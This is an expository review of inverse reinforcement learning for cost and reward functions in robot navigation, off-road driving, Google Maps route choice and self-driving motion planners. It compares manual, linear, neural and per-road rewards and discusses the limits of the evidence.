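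Mehrdad and colleagues then moved the obstacles and the goal. Under the original weights, which they had tuned by hand for the first layout, the trajectory from the learned cost function had twice the cost of the best one. But it avoided the obstacles, which the supposedly best trajectory hit. The researchers guess that their method finds smaller, better balanced weights, and say that this needs more investigation. The result also shows that hand-tuned weights, however readable, can be wrong for a new scene. The researchers generated every demonstration from a linear cost function with the same features, so they did not test what happens when that form is wrong. They also did not test a neural cost function.

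### Interactions without a general network

A designer who wants features to interact does not necessarily need thousands of parameters. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the weighted sum with a distance. The learner finds a target point $\theta$ with one coordinate per feature, and the reward falls as the features $\phi$ move away from it:

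$$R = -\tfrac{1}{2}d(\theta, \phi)^2$$

With ordinary distance, $d^2$ is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, so the features still don't interact. Rusu and colleagues measure the distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with radius. In its simplest version,

$$d = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(\sqrt{1+\|\theta\|^2}\,\sqrt{1+\|\phi\|^2} - \theta\cdot\phi\right)$$

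The second square root contains all the features, so the effect of one depends on the others. With two features and a target of (0, 0), moving one feature to 1 lowers the reward by 0.39. Moving the other to 1 as well lowers it by only a further 0.27, for a total of 0.66. With ordinary distance, each move would lower the reward by 0.5 regardless of the other.

Rusu and colleagues tested this on Objectworld, a simulated grid scattered with coloured objects. A cell's reward is +1 if it is near objects of two particular colours, −1 if it is near only the first colour, and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum of distances cannot express this interaction. On a 32-by-32 grid with 50 objects, the hyperbolic rewards performed better than both a linear reward and a neural one, including in four new layouts of the objects.

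They also modelled visitors walking through a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The features were the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's own two coordinates. A hyperbolic reward with 15 parameters predicted the visitors' paths better than a network with 1,601, though the researchers had only 18 trajectories for training and four for the final test. They then varied the distances to two exhibits at a time and checked whether separate effects could account for the reward. Separate effects did account for the network's reward, so the network had learned no interactions, although it could represent them. The hyperbolic rewards did contain interactions, which were stronger for pairs of exhibits that the same visitors tended to approach, even after the researchers controlled for the distance between the exhibits.

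For a small data set like this one, a modest, well-chosen departure from linearity may help more than a flexible network. However, the geometry then largely determines how the features interact. Fifteen features form 105 pairs, so fifteen parameters cannot set all of those interactions independently.

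## Urban driving: a hand-made cost map used to train a network

A vehicle that drives along footpaths encounters stairs, ramps, bollards, bike racks and underpasses, and ten features would not cover them all. Between 2015 and 2017, a group at the University of Oxford trained neural networks to turn laser scans into a cost map, a grid that assigns a cost to each patch of ground around the vehicle. The networks were meant to replace the group's existing cost map, which was built from hand-written rules, but the existing map also proved useful for training them.

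### From toy grids to Milton Keynes

Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015) introduced the method in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a network with the visit-count gradient derived earlier and tested it on small artificial grids. In Binaryworld, every cell is red or blue. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the 3-by-3 block around it are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum of the nine colours cannot represent this rule. The network learned it from fewer demonstrations than a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical method that assumes similar inputs have similar rewards. On Objectworld, the grid of coloured objects from the previous section, the Gaussian process needed fewer demonstrations than the network. Networks that received only the objects' positions, without designed distances,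 needed still more data but came close to the same performance when they had enough.

In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) scaled the method up to real driving. Over a year, 13 people drove a modified electric golf cart along the pedestrian walkways and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes. The team cut more than 120 kilometres of driving into over 25,000 trajectories, each about 15 metres long. The input grid covers 25 by 25 metres and has 10,000 cells, each 25 centimetres wide. For each cell, the network receives the mean height of the laser points, the variance of their heights, and whether the cell was visible in any scan.

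The manual map uses much the same information. It marks a cell as an obstacle if the laser points in it differ too much in height, and it treats cells without laser data as impassable. It then widens every obstacle by the radius of the smallest circle that encloses the vehicle, so that the planner can treat the vehicle as a point. The group's research vehicles used this map at the time.

To compare the maps, Wulfmeier and colleagues created paths that would hit something and set each network's cost threshold so that it accepted none of them. The manual map also accepted none, but it rejected 44% of the paths that people had driven, while the best network rejected 21%. The gain depended heavily on the network's design. A plain convolutional network rejected 47%, and one that discarded precise positions to tolerate small shifts rejected every path. The best network ran both kinds of processing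 in parallel.

The networks had an advantage over the manual map because nearly every test path shared ground with a path used to train them. In his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning via Imitation, Simulation, and Adaptation*, Wulfmeier (2018) puts the overlap between neighbouring trajectories at 50 to 60%, and the team split the trajectories at random, with 95% for training. The scores are therefore weak evidence of performance on streets that nobody had driven.

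The team also tested a one-degree error in the vehicle's record of one scanner's angle. At 12 metres, this error moves a laser point up or down by about 21 centimetres, so flat ground that both scanners cover appears to have two heights, and the manual rule marks obstacles all over it. With this error, the manual map rejected 97% of the driven paths and the network rejected 53%. The network could learn from the demonstrations that ground with this distorted pattern was drivable, but the manual rule was fixed.

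### Errors only where someone drives

At each cell, the training error is the difference between how often people visit it and how often the model's planner does. With invented visit rates, four cells might look like this:

| Cell | People | Planner | Effect on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footpath that both use | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |
| Ramp that only people use | 0.5 | 0 | Falls |
| Stairs that only the planner uses | 0 | 0.3 | Rises |
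| Flower bed that neither enters | 0 | 0 | None |

Most cells, like the flower bed, give the network little or no error to learn from. A 15-metre path crosses about 60 of the 10,000 cells. The planner's visits cover more cells but still cluster around the demonstrated route. By comparison, a network that learns to label the parts of an image gets an error at every pixel.

The flower bed's cost still changes during training. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so an adjustment made for the footpath also changes the cost of anything with similar patterns, and no training error corrects that cost if it is wrong. Distance adds to the problem because laser points are more spread out farther from the sensor, so a kerb 12 metres away looks different from one 3 metres away. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) found in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost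 Function Learning* that networks trained only on demonstrations produced noisy maps with obstacles that did not exist.

### Learning the manual map first

Their remedy was to pretrain the network to reproduce the manual map's cost for every cell. A computer can generate that map for any scan, so nobody has to label anything, and the network gets an error signal from all 10,000 cells, including the flower bed. The team then trained the network on the demonstrations as before, but lowered the learning rate and stopped early. Wulfmeier describes this as a way to avoid overwriting what the network learned from the manual map.

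| Cost map | Negative log-likelihood | Path distance |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 56.4 | 0.286 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 47.5 | 0.218 |
| Pretrained on the manual map, then refined on demonstrations | 46.8 | 0.182 |

Lower is better in both columns. The negative log-likelihood measures how improbable the driven paths are under the cost map. The path distance, a modified Hausdorff distance, measures how far paths sampled from the model lie from the driven ones. Most of the improvement in likelihood comes from training on the demonstrations, which makes a typical driven path about 7,000 times as probable as it is under the manual map. Pretraining roughly doubles that probability, but it matters more for path distance, where it supplies about a third of the total improvement. Wulfmeier and colleagues give a single figure for each method and don't report how much results vary between training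 runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

*Watch This* treats safety as the more important benefit. A planner needs a map that rejects paths ending in a collision, even if such paths are rare. Precision is the share of accepted paths that are passable, and recall is the share of passable paths that the map accepts. Suppose 100 paths are passable and another 100 end in a collision. At the rates in the paper, the manual map would accept 56 of the passable paths and none of the others, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. A map with 90% precision and 90% recall would accept 90 of the passable paths, so the vehicle would get stuck less often, but it would also accept 10 paths that end in a collision.

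When the team varied the threshold, the network trained only on demonstrations found many paths that the manual map rejected, but with lower precision. Pretraining brought the network's precision close to the manual map's while keeping recall much higher. The team chose the colliding paths itself from laser and camera data, so the precision scores depend on which obstacles it picked.

### Where the manual rules failed

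The manual map made characteristic mistakes in five kinds of place:

| Place | Manual map | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Blocked | The height range within a cell can exceed the threshold |
| Stairs | Passable | The height range within a cell can stay below the threshold |
| Underpass | Blocked | Points from the floor and the ceiling fall in the same cell |
| Bollards | Gap closed | The rule widens each bollard slightly too far |
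| Grass | Passable | Its measurements resemble those of a path |

No single height threshold handles both slopes and stairs, because raising it makes more of both passable. An engineer would need another feature, such as whether the height changes smoothly or in jumps. For underpasses, the rule would have to ignore points above the vehicle's roof. The bollard problem comes partly from treating the vehicle as a circle. A cart 2.4 metres long and 1.2 metres wide fits in a circle 2.7 metres across, so the map marks any gap narrower than 2.7 metres as blocked, although the cart could drive through one half as wide. Each of these failures is fairly easy to fix once someone has noticed it.

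The pretrained network treated slopes as passable and stairs as obstacles, and it widened obstacles only as far as necessary. The evidence is one example scene for each kind of place, with no count of how often the network was right.

The visit counts suggest why training on a map with these mistakes helps a network to avoid them. A pretrained network starts out blocking the ramp, so the planner avoids a route that people take, and training lowers the ramp's cost. The network also starts out allowing the stairs, so the planner cuts across them where people don't, and training raises their cost. The demonstrations can therefore correct the manual map wherever its mistakes affect a route that someone drove, but they have less effect on its costs elsewhere. Wulfmeier and colleagues offer a different but compatible conjecture. They suggest that a network without pretraining uses most of its capacity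 on the narrow strip around the demonstrations, while a pretrained network already has features that describe the rest of the ground. They did not test either explanation separately.

Grass is harder, because laser height measurements barely distinguish a lawn from a path, and pretraining cannot supply information that the inputs lack. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov, 2020) puts the human knowledge into the inputs instead. A designer still has to choose categories such as road, sidewalk and building. The cost network receives a map with the probability that each cell belongs to each category, and learns from demonstrations what each category should cost. In the driving simulator CARLA, the network learned to follow traffic rules from such maps.

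### False obstacles beyond 13 metres

Pretraining did not correct one error. All the learned maps showed obstacles starting about 13 metres from the vehicle, which was the length of the demonstrations. The paths ended there only because the team had cut the recordings into pieces. The planner sometimes explored cells further out, where no demonstration went, so training raised the cost of those cells just as it raised the cost of the stairs. The network could probably recognise distant cells by their sparser laser points, and the training data spuriously correlated distance with ground that people avoid.

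Wulfmeier later presented the effect as a safety benefit, because the length of the demonstrations determines how far out the vehicle relies on its sensors. Limiting that range may well be sensible, but the map does not show whether a high cost at 14 metres comes from a wall or from the end of a recording. A written rule to ignore everything past 13 metres would impose the same limit in a form anyone could read.

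### Other ways to fill in the map

Later researchers have looked for other training signals for ground that nobody drives on. *Spatiotemporal Costmap Inference for MPC via Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a "zeroing" term that gives unvisited cells a high cost. This assumption is cautious, but it also assigns a high cost to passable ground that nobody used.

Much of the recent work concerns off-road driving, where height rules are known to mistake tall, soft vegetation for a solid obstacle. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) tested learned maps on a real vehicle. The vehicle needed 57% fewer interventions with their networks, which also estimated their own uncertainty, than with a cost based on geometry alone.

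Feedback is even sparser on the larger maps now in use. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) uses a map 100 metres across with 40-centimetre cells, so a 50-metre demonstration crosses about 125 of 62,500 cells. The network learns costs by maximum entropy IRL and also learns to fill in terrain the vehicle has not yet seen. The correct answers for this second task come from sensor data recorded later in the same drive, so it needs neither labels nor a manual cost. Adding it improved the planned paths for every type of map tested. Some of the benefit of pretraining in Oxford may likewise have come from having a training error in almost every cell, whatever the network was learning to predict. However, filling in terrain does not teach the network which terrain is dangerous.

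Hand-written rules can do that, and Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, apply them throughout training instead of only before it. They predict how passable the ground is from satellite images and aerial laser scans, using GPS traces of real drives. Their method drops IRL, because the traces come from unknown vehicles. It takes driven ground as passable and treats everything else as unknown, so the traces alone do not settle the value of ground away from the routes. Rules for slope, sudden changes in height and laser brightness cover the whole map. For a slope of angle $s$, the target is

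$$\exp\left(-\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

with $\sigma = 0.445$ radians. This gives 1 on flat ground and about 0.5 at 30 degrees. Each rule has a weight of at most 0.04 in training, against 1 for the driven paths, so the rules guide the network without overruling the evidence from real drives. In field trials, a robot with these maps needed about 85% fewer interventions than one that planned only from its own sensors. That comparison shows the value of a long-range map but does not isolate the contribution of the rules.

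### Learning only a correction

Wulfmeier and colleagues ended their 2016 paper with another way to use the manual cost, which was to keep it in the final objective and train a network only on what it gets wrong:

$$C(s) = C_{\text{manual}}(s) + r_\theta(s)$$

The training procedure hardly changes, because the manual term has no parameters to adjust. After pretraining, the manual map remains only as an influence on the network's parameters, and refinement can erase that influence anywhere, even in places no demonstration covers. With a learned correction, the manual cost stays in the sum, and a person can plot $r_\theta$ to see where the total differs from the manual cost and by how much. An engineer can also limit this difference. If $r_\theta$ must lie between −0.2 and 0.2, a cell with a manual cost of 1 can never fall below 0.8. The same limit would keep the underpass closed, however many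 people drove through it.

Learning a correction $r_\theta$ to the manual cost does not solve the problem of sparse feedback, because training does not push $r_\theta$ towards zero in unvisited cells unless the engineer adds a penalty for large corrections. The vehicle must also keep computing the manual cost while it drives, so a scanner tilted by one degree would add false obstacles to that cost, which the network would have to cancel. A pretrained network does not need the manual rule after training.

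Wulfmeier reported no test of the idea in his thesis chapter on cost maps. The closest later test is *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), in which robot arms and simulated walking robots learned from preferences between pairs of short movements. The method adds a learned correction, limited to between −1 and 1, to an existing reward. In a simulated button-pressing task, the existing reward was a network trained on demonstrations. Fine-tuning that network on preferences stalled at a 20% success rate, while keeping it fixed and learning a correction reached 100%.

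Cao and colleagues attribute the failure of fine-tuning to the abrupt change of training objective, but fine-tuning doesn't always fail in this way. The Oxford network improved after a similar change, from copying a map to matching visits, and its low learning rate and early stopping may have helped. The route rewards that Google's researchers fine-tuned from a manual baseline also improved.

The best starting reward depended on the task. On the button task, with 10% of the preference labels wrong, correcting a hand-written reward based on distances led to success 98.8% of the time, compared with 46.5% for correcting the demonstration-based reward and 16% for a method with no prior reward. In simulated tasks where the robot worked from camera images, however, the demonstration-based reward was the best starting point. A physical arm was also tested on picking up a block and carrying it to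 a target. After 800,000 steps of simulated training, it succeeded 95% of the time with a prior that rewarded only moving the hand towards the block, and never without a prior.

The team also reversed the sign of a hand-written reward, so that it penalised what it should have rewarded, and the robot still reached 100%. The correction network receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn to undo the prior. This helps when the prior is wrong, but it also means that adding a manual rule to a learned objective does not guarantee that the machine will follow it. An engineer who needs a safety rule to hold regardless of the data has to limit the correction much more tightly or enforce the rule outside the learned objective, as some later driving planners do.

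## Route choice in Google Maps: linear, neural and per-road rewards compared

Google Maps provided a much larger trial of learned corrections to a hand-made objective. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes, Abueg and colleagues fitted several forms of reward to the same recorded trips: a weighted sum of features, a neural network, and a separate value for every road segment. The team included Wulfmeier, who had worked on the Oxford cost maps.

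### The road graph, the trips and the manual baseline

Someone who asks for directions usually wants a fast route, but may also care about hills, safety, scenery or road conditions. The team represented the world's roads as a graph with about 200 million states. Each road segment has a travel time predicted from past traffic, and fixed properties such as length, surface, speed limit and road type.

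The demonstrations are anonymised trips by people who had navigation switched on. The team trained on 110 million routes and evaluated on 10 million, all from the same two weeks. The training and evaluation trips took place on different days but on the same road network. The average car trip is 9.7 kilometres long and crosses about 100 road segments. Because navigation was on, many travellers were presumably following a route Google Maps had suggested, which would bias the data towards the criteria it already used to choose routes.

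The baseline for the comparison is those existing costs, which combine the predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The researchers received the baseline ready-made and could not see all the features it used.

The planner recommends a route by searching the graph for the path with the highest total reward. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that Google computes the reward of every segment in advance and stores the results, so a complicated reward does not make travellers wait longer for directions. Linear costs therefore lack the computational advantage here that they have in model-predictive control.

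Training compares how often people's routes and the model's routes use each road segment, as in the Oxford study. Considering every possible route is slow, so the team's algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), spreads probability over alternatives for a limited number of steps and then follows the single best path to the destination. With a limit of 10 steps, it trained 70% faster than the full maximum entropy method and was slightly more accurate. The team also divided the world into regions and gave each its own reward parameters.

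### Four forms of reward on the same trips

Worldwide, the linear reward has 3,900 weights and the neural reward has 144,000 parameters. Each region probably has only about 20 linear weights, or a network with roughly 700 parameters, given these totals and the network's two hidden layers of 18 units.

The third form has one value for every road segment, 360 million in all. The values start at zero and act as corrections to the manual baseline's costs, because the team fine-tuned every model from that baseline. Training penalises the absolute size of each value, which keeps it near zero unless a different value fits the trips clearly better. The fourth form adds the per-road values to the network's output.

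The team compared the reward forms in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Cologne, Manila and Orlando. Accuracy is the share of test trips for which the planner's best route exactly matched the route actually taken. The last column gives the negative log-likelihood for car trips, where lower is better.

| Reward | Accuracy, cars | Accuracy, two-wheelers | Negative log-likelihood, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
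| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% | – |
| Manual baseline | 42.7% | 44.8% | – |
| Linear | 45.5% | 49.4% | 3.93 |
| Network | 46.3% | 50.0% | 3.59 |
| Per-road values | 49.3% | 54.1% | 26.75 |
| Network plus per-road values | 50.3% | 55.6% | 2.88 |

For cars, learning linear weights gained 2.8 percentage points over the manual baseline. Compared with the linear reward, the network gained only 0.7 points, per-road values gained 3.7, and the two together gained 4.8. With 360,000 test trips, the network's advantage is too large to be an accident of which trips were in the test, but it is modest for a model with 37 times as many parameters. The network had no advantage over the linear reward in how much of each route overlapped with the real one.

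The learning algorithm mattered less. With the combined reward, RHIP reached 50.3%, the full maximum entropy method 50.1%, and a Bayesian method 49.9%. RHIP's lead over the runner-up has a p-value of 0.051, so it could be due to chance. Only a margin-based method did much worse, at 46.8%. In the highway study, by contrast, the fitting method mattered more than the form of the cost.

### Why individual roads mattered more than a network

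The linear reward and the neural network use the same features, so each gives equal rewards to two streets with the same length, surface, speed limit, road type and predicted travel time, even if local drivers always take one and avoid the other. A per-road value can capture this difference, whether it comes from a badly timed traffic light or a mistake in the map.

The per-road model is also a weighted sum, but it takes the identity of each road segment as an additional input, much like the table of weights that Abbeel and Ng described. Adding this input produced a much larger gain than replacing the weighted sum with a neural network, which implies that on these roads the features left out far more of what determines people's routes than the linear rule did.

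This is weaker evidence against networks in general. A network with 18 units per layer is tiny, and a larger one might have learned more from the same features. The manual baseline may also have already included the most useful interactions, since engineers had spent time noticing and penalising them.

The test also suited the per-road values, because drivers in the training data had used most of the test roads. The training routes contain roughly 11 billion segment crossings, or about 30 per value on average, though motorways get many more than cul-de-sacs. If roadworks closed a street for the whole fortnight, its value would fall as if drivers disliked it, and the test would not reveal the error because the test trips come from the same fortnight.

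### Reading the per-road values

A person can inspect the per-road model's 360 million numbers by looking only at the largest ones. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private property because it has a large gate, so Google Maps avoided the road and sent drivers down a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through it. The per-road model learned a large positive value for that segment, which restored the direct route.

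Barnes and colleagues found other examples by looking for the largest values in a region. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, and the model learned a large negative value there. In Syracuse, a segment that is only occasionally closed caused another detour. The corrections often occur in groups of neighbouring segments affected by the same data error. Barnes recommends examining segments where the learned reward differs greatly from the baseline to improve routes.

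Per-road values are readable in a different way from the ten highway weights. A weight on unpaved roads describes a preference that applies everywhere, while a per-road value shows where people's behaviour departs from the baseline, and someone then has to look at the map to find out why. The Nottingham value cancels a mistaken penalty and doesn't mean that drivers like gates. If an engineer corrected the map without retraining the model, the bonus would remain and make the road too attractive.

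Individual values are also ambiguous. Suppose the reward drops by 5 on every segment leading into a town square and rises by 5 on every segment leading out. Routes through the square keep the same total reward, routes that end there all lose 5, and routes that start there all gain 5, so nobody's best route changes. This is potential shaping again, and a per-road model can represent it directly. The penalty on the absolute size of the corrections helps by favouring small ones when several sets fit equally well.

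In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers learn route and activity choices, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a flexible reward can absorb almost anything that affects the recorded data. In their example, a traveller who avoids a toll road may dislike paying, have to reach a school by a deadline, lack a car or not know about the road. Other traffic may have made the road slow, or a gap in the GPS record may have hidden the trip. An unrestricted reward can fit all six cases. The cause may hardly matter for recommending tomorrow's route, and in Nottingham it was useful that the reward absorbed a map error. But predicting the effect of abolishing the toll would require knowing which explanation was right.

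### Roads without data

If neither the recorded travellers nor the planner uses a segment, its value gets no training signal and stays at zero. The route planner then relies on the baseline for that segment, or on the network in the combined model. The same applies to a road that opens after training.

The per-road values learned for Nottingham can't be applied to Leicester, even where the streets look identical. Barnes and colleagues rejected the idea of training in a small area and using the result worldwide, partly because it would rule out their best reward. A feature-based reward can at least score any road with known features. The combined model uses the network for what similar roads have in common and the per-road values for what is specific to each one.

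### Accurate routes with poor probabilities

The per-road model has the second-best accuracy in the table but by far the worst likelihood. A negative log-likelihood of 3.59 means that the model gave the route a person took a probability of about 1 in 36, as a geometric average over trips. The per-road model's 26.75 means a probability of about 1 in 400 billion. The same thing happened with the Bayesian and full maximum entropy methods, so RHIP is not the cause.

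The paper's appendix gives no reason, but the scale of the rewards is a plausible one. If two routes have rewards of −100 and −110, the maximum entropy model gives the second a probability of about 0.005%. Dividing both rewards by 10 raises that probability to 27%. The planner recommends the first route in both cases, so accuracy does not change. But when a person takes the second route, the negative log-likelihood is 10 with the original rewards and only 1.3 with the scaled ones.

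A linear or neural model can scale down every road's reward at once by adjusting a few parameters. The per-road model would have to change millions of separate values, which the penalty on their size discourages. It can correct the order of routes in particular places while remaining far too confident everywhere. Adding the network lowered the score to 2.88, the best in the table. This fits the explanation, but the team did not test it.

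Overconfidence does little harm in an application that recommends one route. It would be a serious problem for a city forecasting how many drivers will use each of two bridges, because the per-road model would predict that nearly all of them would take the same one. The per-road values rank last by likelihood alone, but a study that reported only accuracy would not have revealed their overconfidence.

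### What people supplied before learning began

The Google team started from a cost that engineers had tuned, much as the Oxford team had pretrained a network on a manual cost map. The linear and neural rewards began within 2% of the manual baseline. Starting from the tuned cost gave the learner sensible costs for roads with few trips, and possibly information that its own features lacked. Barnes and colleagues don't report a version that started without it, so how much it helped is unknown.

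The baseline's penalties raised accuracy for cars from 40.3% to 42.7% but lowered it for two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters, from 45.1% to 44.8%. Learning a linear reward then raised accuracy by 4.6 points for two-wheelers and 2.8 for cars. Perhaps the engineers had designed the penalties mainly for car drivers.

The researchers also required every segment's reward to be zero or negative. Without this rule, if even one segment were mistakenly given a reward of +1 and a driver could turn round at each end, the best plan would be to drive back and forth along it forever. The rule also lets the planner use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest path, which requires that no segment have a negative length. Here, a segment's length is its reward with the sign flipped.

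The constraint applies to the total reward, so a per-road correction can still be positive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gated road in Nottingham has a reward of −300, made up of −20 for travel and −280 for being private. A correction of +280 raises the total to −20, which satisfies the constraint.

The sign constraint assumes that no stretch of road is worth driving for its own sake. A scenic coast road can have a small penalty, but never a positive reward that would justify extra distance by itself. For a linear reward whose features are never negative, an engineer can enforce the constraint by keeping every weight at or below zero. The learner then cannot assign a positive reward to unpaved roads merely because many of them lead to popular beaches. The constraint also limits potential shaping. In the town square example, shaping cannot reduce the penalty on any segment leading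 out below zero.

Loops can still cause problems when rewards are at or below zero. Suppose each junction offers three exits, so the number of possible paths triples with every added segment. In the full maximum entropy model, if the reward for each segment is above $-\ln 3$, or about −1.1, the number of paths grows with length faster than each path's probability shrinks, and the sum over all paths becomes infinite. Barnes and colleagues saw this as sudden spikes in the training error when rewards came too close to zero. They proved that for a linear reward, the set of weights that keep the sum finite is convex, so any weighted average of two such settings also keeps it finite. RHIP avoids the problem for every form of reward because it considers alternatives for only a limited number of steps.

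Several experts, each with at least five years of experience maintaining routing databases, helped clean the trips. The researchers still expected some bad routes to remain and to cause their model to learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want.

### Outside the training region, and worldwide

To test whether preferences differ by region, the team evaluated the rewards learned in each of five regions on the other four. Accuracy fell in 18 of the 20 combinations, and the average loss over all 20 was about 2.5%. The losses varied widely. Barcelona's reward did 9.1% worse in Syracuse than Syracuse's own, while Syracuse's reward did only 0.2% worse in Barcelona than Barcelona's own. These results apply only to rewards computed from features, because per-road values cannot be transferred between regions.

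Barnes and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of local preferences, but it could also come from differences in the maps. If one country's database labels a narrow lane a minor road and another's labels it a residential street, the same preferences will produce different weights. The team did not compare linear and neural rewards in this test, so the test does not show whether the network's extra flexibility made its rewards transfer less well.

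The team then trained the combined reward on the whole world, which took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over a large cluster. It matched 49.6% of car routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for the manual baseline, a relative gain of 15.9%. Accuracy was about the same in large and small regions. The often-quoted gain of 24.1% for two-wheelers comes from the experimental cities, because worldwide data for them were unavailable. The team trained no linear or purely neural reward worldwide, so the comparison between forms of reward covers only the nine cities.

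### Later work on route preferences

Even the best of these rewards fails to match about half of the routes people take. The match must be exact, so one different segment out of a hundred counts as a failure. But using a single reward for each road also limits accuracy, because two people making the same trip at the same time may choose different routes. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2026) cites earlier findings that typically only 40 to 60% of travellers take the fastest route, even after allowing for congestion. The 40.3% in Google's nine cities is at the bottom of that range.

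Kim and colleagues use a network to predict each road's perceived cost for a particular driver on a particular trip, based on data about the driver, the trip and current traffic. A standard solver then finds the path with the lowest total cost. The network predicts the logarithm of each cost, which ensures that every cost is positive. Multiplying all costs by the same positive number would leave the best path unchanged, so the researchers add a penalty that keeps the costs near average travel times. This removes the ambiguity in scale and makes the costs easier to interpret. The method reproduced recorded routes better than the route-choice models they compared it with.

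*Inverse Optimization Latent Variable Models for Learning Costs Applied to Route Problems* (2025) also allows for more than one set of preferences. It learns a space of possible costs from taxi routes, and different points in that space give the same roads different costs, and so different best paths between the same two places. Other researchers still prefer a few designed quantities. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 714 road segments in Shanghai by fuel use, comfort and travel time, so that a person can compare the best routes for each of these three criteria.

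For cities without recorded trips, *GTG* (2025) models the cost of a road as a weighted sum of observable costs, such as travel time, plus a learned hidden cost. The hidden term resembles Google's per-road correction, but it has to work on roads that nobody in the training data used. The method assumes that people in different cities combine these costs in the same way. Google's out-of-region test suggests that this is only approximately true, and that the error depends heavily on the pair of cities. Tran and colleagues found that in 2026 there was still limited evidence that learned rewards transfer between road networks, and limited evidence about how well they predict people's responses to real changes such as new tolls or closures.

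## Driving planners that combine learned costs with designed rules

Google's planner chooses which roads to take. The car must then compute how to steer and brake among other vehicles several times a second. Planners that use a learned cost for this usually propose many trajectories for the next few seconds, assign each one a cost, and start driving the one with the lowest cost.

Engineers usually design the first step, generating paths, by hand because paths that a car can physically follow are fairly easy to generate. Learning is more useful for scoring those paths. Engineers can add rules at several points, and complete driving systems differ mainly in where they apply them.

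### A cost for every place and moment

The Neural Motion Planner came from Uber's self-driving group and the University of Toronto. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, trained a network on laser scans and a detailed map of lanes, traffic lights and stop signs. The network divides an area of about 140 by 80 metres into 20-centimetre cells and gives each cell a cost at seven moments over three seconds, nearly two million costs in all. Unlike the Oxford group's laser-based maps, it can give a patch of road a high cost now and a low cost two seconds later, because another car will have left by then. The planner samples straight lines, arcs and steadily tightening curves at various accelerations, adds up the costs along each, and picks the one with the lowest total.

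Nobody can label two million costs, so training compares the human driver's trajectory with sampled alternatives. At each moment $t$ the error is

$$\big[\hat c_t - c_t + d_t + \gamma_t\big]_+$$

where $\hat c_t$ is the cost of the human's position, $c_t$ is the cost of the alternative's position, and $d_t$ is the distance between them. The term $\gamma_t$ is a fixed amount that applies only if the alternative breaks a traffic rule at that moment, for example by hitting a vehicle or moving off before a light changes. The brackets turn negative values into zero, so the error disappears once the alternative costs enough more than the human's choice. Nobody computes $\gamma_t$ while the car drives.

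On 1,000 test scenarios, 0.78% of the paths planned with the learned cost hit another vehicle within three seconds, compared with 1.72% for a network that imitated the driver directly and 2.21% for a manual cost. The manual cost was crude, with one value for road, one for detected objects and one for everything else, so its result is weak evidence of what careful design can achieve. Removing the traffic-rule term from training raised the learned cost's collision rate to 1.40%, so much of its advantage over imitation came from a designed rule.

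### Designed costs over learned maps

*MP3* (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021) returned to a weighted sum but used a network to compute its inputs. MP3 drives without a detailed map. Its network predicts layers with fixed meanings: where the road is, how far away the nearest usable lane is and which way it runs, where the intersections are, and where vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists are and will go. Engineers wrote the costs that use these layers. The off-road cost, for example, is the highest probability of undrivable ground among the cells the car would cover. If the worst cell has a 70% chance of being road, the cost is 0.3. Another cost multiplies the car's speed by the uncertainty about the lane, which makes the car slow down where the predicted map is unclear. The team trained the layers first, froze them, and then learned only the weights of the sum.

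MP3 finished 74% of 164 difficult simulated scenarios without colliding, leaving the road or its route, or entering oncoming traffic. The Neural Motion Planner finished 23%, and a version that also received turning commands finished 21%. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the form of the cost, because MP3 also took its candidate trajectories from recorded human driving and learned from map and route labels.

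The same study shows that a planner's results can depend on whether the test lets it drive. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path from a recorded moment but never carries it out. In a closed-loop test, the planner carries out its decisions, and they affect the situations it faces later. Two imitation networks came closest to the human path in the open-loop test but finished none of the closed-loop scenarios.

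### What a displayed cost map lets an engineer check

Researchers often call a cost map interpretable because they can display it. Zeng and colleagues make this claim, as does *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020), which builds a cost map from camera images and uses it to score 1,000 template trajectories.

Such a display shows an engineer whether the areas occupied by parked cars have high costs, whether the low-cost region follows the lane, and whether there are two low-cost ways past an obstacle. If the car chose a strange path, the engineer can add up the costs along that path and a better one and find the moment when the totals diverge. Engineers can't make comparable checks on a network that outputs only steering commands.

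The display does not show why a cell has a high cost. A high cost beside a parked van could come from the van, from the kerb, or from people rarely driving there in the training data, which caused the false obstacles beyond 13 metres in the Oxford maps. A picture of one scene also does not show what the cost would be if a child were standing by the van.

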